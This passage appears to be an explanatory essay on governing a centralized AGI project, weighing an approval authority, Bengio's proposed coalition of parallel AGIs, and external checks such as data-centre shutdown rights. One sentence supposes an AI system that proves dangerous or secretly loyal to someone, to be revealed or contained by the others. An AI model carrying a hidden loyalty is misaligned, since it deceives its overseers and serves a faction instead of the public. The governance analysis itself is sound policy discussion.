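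The body would see every new model first. In the version discussed, it could also build AI research agents for its own work, which might be the most powerful systems of all. The companies would depend on it as radio operators depended on RCA, which refused to sell vacuum tubes to its rivals. A right to buy models would protect the companies only if someone could force the body to sell recent ones.

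Alternatively, the labs could stay separate but need a common authority's approval to train a significantly more capable AI. The authority could slow them all down at once, as in Gan's common rule, without having its own frontier model. Scher thinks rules this strict amount to centralization, because one authority would decide who may train what. The authority would have less power to abuse than a single developer, but a president could still use it to favour friendly labs. Several sets of weights would also need protection.

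Another commenter preferred a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, for a coalition that would develop several AGIs at the same pace, each on its own computers. If one system proved dangerous or secretly loyal to someone, the others might help reveal or contain it. But the members would have to trust one another not to train ahead of schedule.

Limits on any of these bodies would be easiest to enforce early, while the body still needed outside money, chips and researchers. Congress could refuse funds, and staff could resign. Those threats would be much weaker once AI did most of the research and brought in enough money. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its rules at that point. Unlike a competing lab, a monopoly wouldn't need customers to survive. It would share its models only because a rule required it to, and its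 leaders or the president could change that rule.

Limits on the project would be more likely to last if other organisations could enforce them. Separate companies could own the data centres and have the right to shut them down. Independent labs could hold copies of recent models, with enough compute to run them and experts to inspect them. Each copy would give thieves another target, so the government would have to accept somewhat weaker security in exchange for a check on its own project.
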